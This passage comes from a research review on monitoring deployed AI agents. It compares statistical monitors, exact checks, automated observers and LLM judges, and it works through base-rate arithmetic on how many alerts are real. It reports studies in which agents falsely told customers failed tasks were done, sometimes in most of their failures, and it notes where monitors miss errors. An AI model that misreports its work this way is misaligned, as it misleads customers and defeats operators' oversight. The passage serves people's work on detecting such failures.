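An injected fault can also give the monitor more time to catch a failure. Dubey tested the monitor on AFTraj-2K, a collection of runs from another project. Of the failed runs, 61% ended within three steps of the first error, and the monitor caught none of them. Only 7% lasted at least nine more steps, and it caught 51% of those. Overall, it detected 4.8% of the failures. Dubey had set the limit to allow false alarms on 5% of healthy runs, so flagging 5% of runs at random would have caught about as many failures.

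Tests also usually keep the agent unchanged between calibration and use. When Dubey calibrated the monitor on an agent using a Qwen model and applied it to one using a Llama model, the monitor raised false alarms on 75% of healthy runs. Recalibrating it on healthy Llama runs restored its performance. Operators who often change models or prompts would have to keep collecting healthy runs and recalibrating.

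### Exact checks and immediate repair

Dubey got much better results from two checks that need no statistics than from a statistical monitor. One check recalculates the total in the agent's answer from the tool results it received. The other confirms that the agent made every tool call the task requires. On the same runs, the two checks together caught 96% of failures and raised no false alarms on 63 healthy runs, while the statistical monitor caught 54% and raised 11 false alarms.

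Dubey had written the checks after looking at failures in those runs, so a fairer test used 120 new runs. The checks caught 93% of the failures and flagged none of the 64 healthy runs, though the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 4.6%. The tasks also suited the checks unusually well, because each had a total that software could recalculate and a known list of required calls. If a tool returns a wrong but plausible number, the recalculated total will also be wrong and the check will miss the error.

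When a check failed, Dubey's software could return the agent to the last step where it had gathered facts and let it try again. In 55 failed runs, retrying alone succeeded 16% of the time. Telling the agent which check had failed raised this to 45%, and also giving it the correct total did not help. Across all 120 runs in the repair test, naming the failed check raised the success rate from 52% to 73%, and no correct answer became wrong. However, this repairs single runs and doesn't fix the bug that produced the errors.

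### Wu's automatic reader

In *When Errors Become Narratives*, a person reading the assistant's output noticed most of the silent failures. Wu then built an automated observer to do some of that reading. It first applies five fixed rules, each based on a past incident. One checks for error codes in text meant for the user, and another checks for blog posts presented as proof. If a rule matches, a language model judges the text and must quote the evidence word for word. The software discards any quotation it cannot find in the text.

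Wu first worked out how many of 24 past incidents such an observer could have noticed. Sixteen had left no text for it to read, for example because a job never ran. It could have noticed three fully and five partly. Tested alone, the fixed rules caught all six examples of known failures and flagged none of four sound texts, but they missed all four examples of new kinds of failure.

The observer then had a trial phase in which its alerts were recorded but had no effect. On its first run, it mistook a repeated star rating for filler text. Wu corrected the rule, and the next 26 days passed without an alert. Before reading the trial data, Wu had written down three conditions for live use:

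- No false alarm that would keep recurring remained unfixed.
- The observer had raised at least one correct alert, or none at all.
- It cost almost nothing on days without an alert.

A monitor that could never raise an alert would meet all three conditions. Wu accepted this, reasoning that such a monitor does no harm, even if its value is unproven.

The live test was supposed to last 14 days from 26 July, but Wu obtained usable data for only 12 of them. The observer raised no alerts on those days, so its precision, the share of alerts that are correct, is undefined. Under rules Wu had fixed in advance, this did not count as a success. The test also did not measure how many failures the observer would miss, because nobody found one that it should have caught in that time. Having no alerts in 12 days is still compatible with a false alarm on up to about one day in five.

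By 5 October, the observer had made 56 more live entries without an alert. In August, however, Wu noticed that a nightly report had invented a label for the reliability of its sources and had overrated a social media post. None of the observer's five rules could detect either error, so Wu added a sixth. A person still has to find new kinds of problems before the observer can check for them every day.

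Wu also recorded ten silent failures in the observer itself. It once read only the first 2,000 characters of an intact file and reported that the file was cut off. On its first live day, its alerts could not affect the assistant's quality scores as intended because the software added them after preparing the scoring request.

### Agents that report false success

When an agent fails but tells the customer the task is done, nobody has a reason to check. Ge and colleagues cite Advani's (2026) study of this problem, *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, which used only benchmark runs. Most came from tau2-bench, where agents serve simulated customers and are graded on the final state of a database.

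Of 9,876 runs with eight families of models, 1,730 failed. The agent claimed success in 36% of those failures and admitted the problem or handed over to a person in 44%. The remaining 21% were unclear. Agents falsely claimed success in 45% of failures in airline tasks and 47% in retail tasks, but only 3% in telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could also check the result. Advani warns that one such setting is not enough to show that the customer's checks caused the lower rate. The rate of false claims among failures also varied by model, from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking.

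Judges were poor at spotting false success. Advani scored them by AUROC, the chance that a judge gives a randomly chosen false success a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen real one. Across five judge models and five ways of prompting them, the best score was 0.64, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Giving that judge the full task requirements did not help. The judges tended to take confident closing words as evidence that the agent had done the work.

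*Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) reports on a judge that called 99% of test runs failures when about 90% had failed. Its confidence ranked the runs no better than chance (0.43). Dubey tested Gemini 2.5 Flash as a judge. It detected 55% of injected faults and raised false alarms 5% of the time, whereas an earlier simulation in the same study had assumed 90% and 2%. The judge caught all 21 changes of goal but only 18% of corrupted data, while the statistical monitor caught all the corrupted data in that set. An operator who can run both may therefore want to combine them.

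Judges can do better when the failure is visible in what they receive. *RUIBench* (2026) tested two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, on robot tasks. Claude Code claimed completion in 82% of its failed runs, and Codex in 71%. A fresh judge that received only the final camera images, which the agents had also received, recognised 70% of Claude Code's false claims and 81% of Codex's. Advani's judges did not see the final state of the database, even when they received the full task requirements.

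Advani's alternative is a simple classifier that learns which words and phrases are common in false successes. It scored 0.83 on tasks it had not seen in training. But because it learned vocabulary specific to one setting, it scored at most 0.70 when trained on airline tasks and tested on retail tasks, or the reverse. Adding 50 to 100 labelled examples of each kind from the new setting raised this to between 0.79 and 0.83. Naagarajan and Streif found a similar weakness in another monitor based on wording, whose score fell from 0.81 to 0.55 when a different model played the customer.

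When each method flagged 10% of runs, the classifier found 72% of false successes and the best judge found 13%. This comparison is misleading because the published figures imply that about 7% of the classifier's test runs were false successes, compared with about 45% of the judge's. With a 45% share, even a perfect judge that flags only 10% of runs can find no more than 22% of false successes. The classifier still has a higher AUROC, which does not depend on that share, at 0.83 compared with 0.64 for the judge.

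### How many alerts would be real?

The share of alerts that are real depends heavily on how common failures are. Let *p* be the share of runs that fail, *r* the share of failures that the monitor flags, and *f* the share of healthy runs that it flags by mistake. Then

share of alerts that are real = *rp* / (*rp* + *f*(1 − *p*))

When Advani's classifier flagged 10% of runs, it caught 72% of false successes, and half of its alerts were correct. False successes made up 7% of runs, so the classifier wrongly flagged about 5.4% of successful runs.

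Suppose an operator used this classifier on an agent with 2,000 runs a day, of which 1% were false successes and the rest were real successes.

| | Runs | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| False successes | 20 | 14 |
| Successful runs | 1,980 | 107 |
| Total | 2,000 | 121 |

Only 14 of the 121 alerts (12%) would be real. Checking them all at ten minutes each would take staff about 20 hours a day. If false successes occurred in only 0.1% of runs, there would be about 75 false alarms for every real one. Naagarajan and Streif report the same pattern for their monitor, which used a model's internal activations. With false alarms on 10% of healthy runs, 25% of its alerts were real when 5% of runs failed, and 6% were real when 1% of runs failed.

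Flagging fewer runs reduces false alarms but misses more failures. When Advani's classifier flagged only the most suspicious 5% of runs, it found 51% of false successes. At that limit, about a quarter of its alerts in the invented example would be real.

Such a monitor can still help people choose which runs to read. Someone reading 121 randomly chosen runs would expect to find about one false success, compared with 14 among the flagged runs. Both Advani and Naagarajan and Streif recommend using their monitors this way, with people making the final decision. If an exact database check is possible, an operator could apply it to every flagged run before anyone reads the trace.

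"False-alarm rate" can mean the share of successful runs that trigger an alert, which is 5.4% in this example, or the share of alerts that are false, which is 88%. Ge and colleagues point out that one security study measures false positives among live alerts in one place and among benchmark tasks in another, so that study's percentages cannot be compared with each other.

### What operators report

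*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), collects the problems that people face with monitoring. It draws on 87 papers and three workshops held in 2025 with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. It records what people said and wrote, but does not measure how common each problem is.

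Monitors can miss errors because the parts of an AI system often run on different machines and keep separate logs, which are hard to collect and match. The evidence for the double refund would be spread across the harness's trace, the payment tool's log and the shop's accounts, so a monitor with access only to the trace would miss the error.

Operators also often lack ground truth, meaning reliable labels for which runs succeeded. These labels may arrive late, cost too much or never exist. Without them, an operator can't train Advani's classifier, select healthy runs for Dubey's statistical monitor or tell how many alerts are real. Workshop participants also asked how to establish a performance baseline and how far a system may depart from it before someone has to act.

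More alerts mean more work for human reviewers, and the report cites warnings that reviewers may not keep up with the speed and complexity of AI systems. Participants said that requiring a person in the loop raises costs, and they were also concerned about privacy. Asking users for feedback is a poor substitute because most people ignore pop-up surveys and those who answer tend to be unhappy.

One participant said it was unclear "what the plan is for when an anomaly is detected". Before switching on a monitor, an operator has to decide how to respond to alerts, including who reads them and which ones should stop the agent immediately. In the invented refund agent example, stopping the agent after every alert would interrupt 107 successful runs a day to catch 14 failures.
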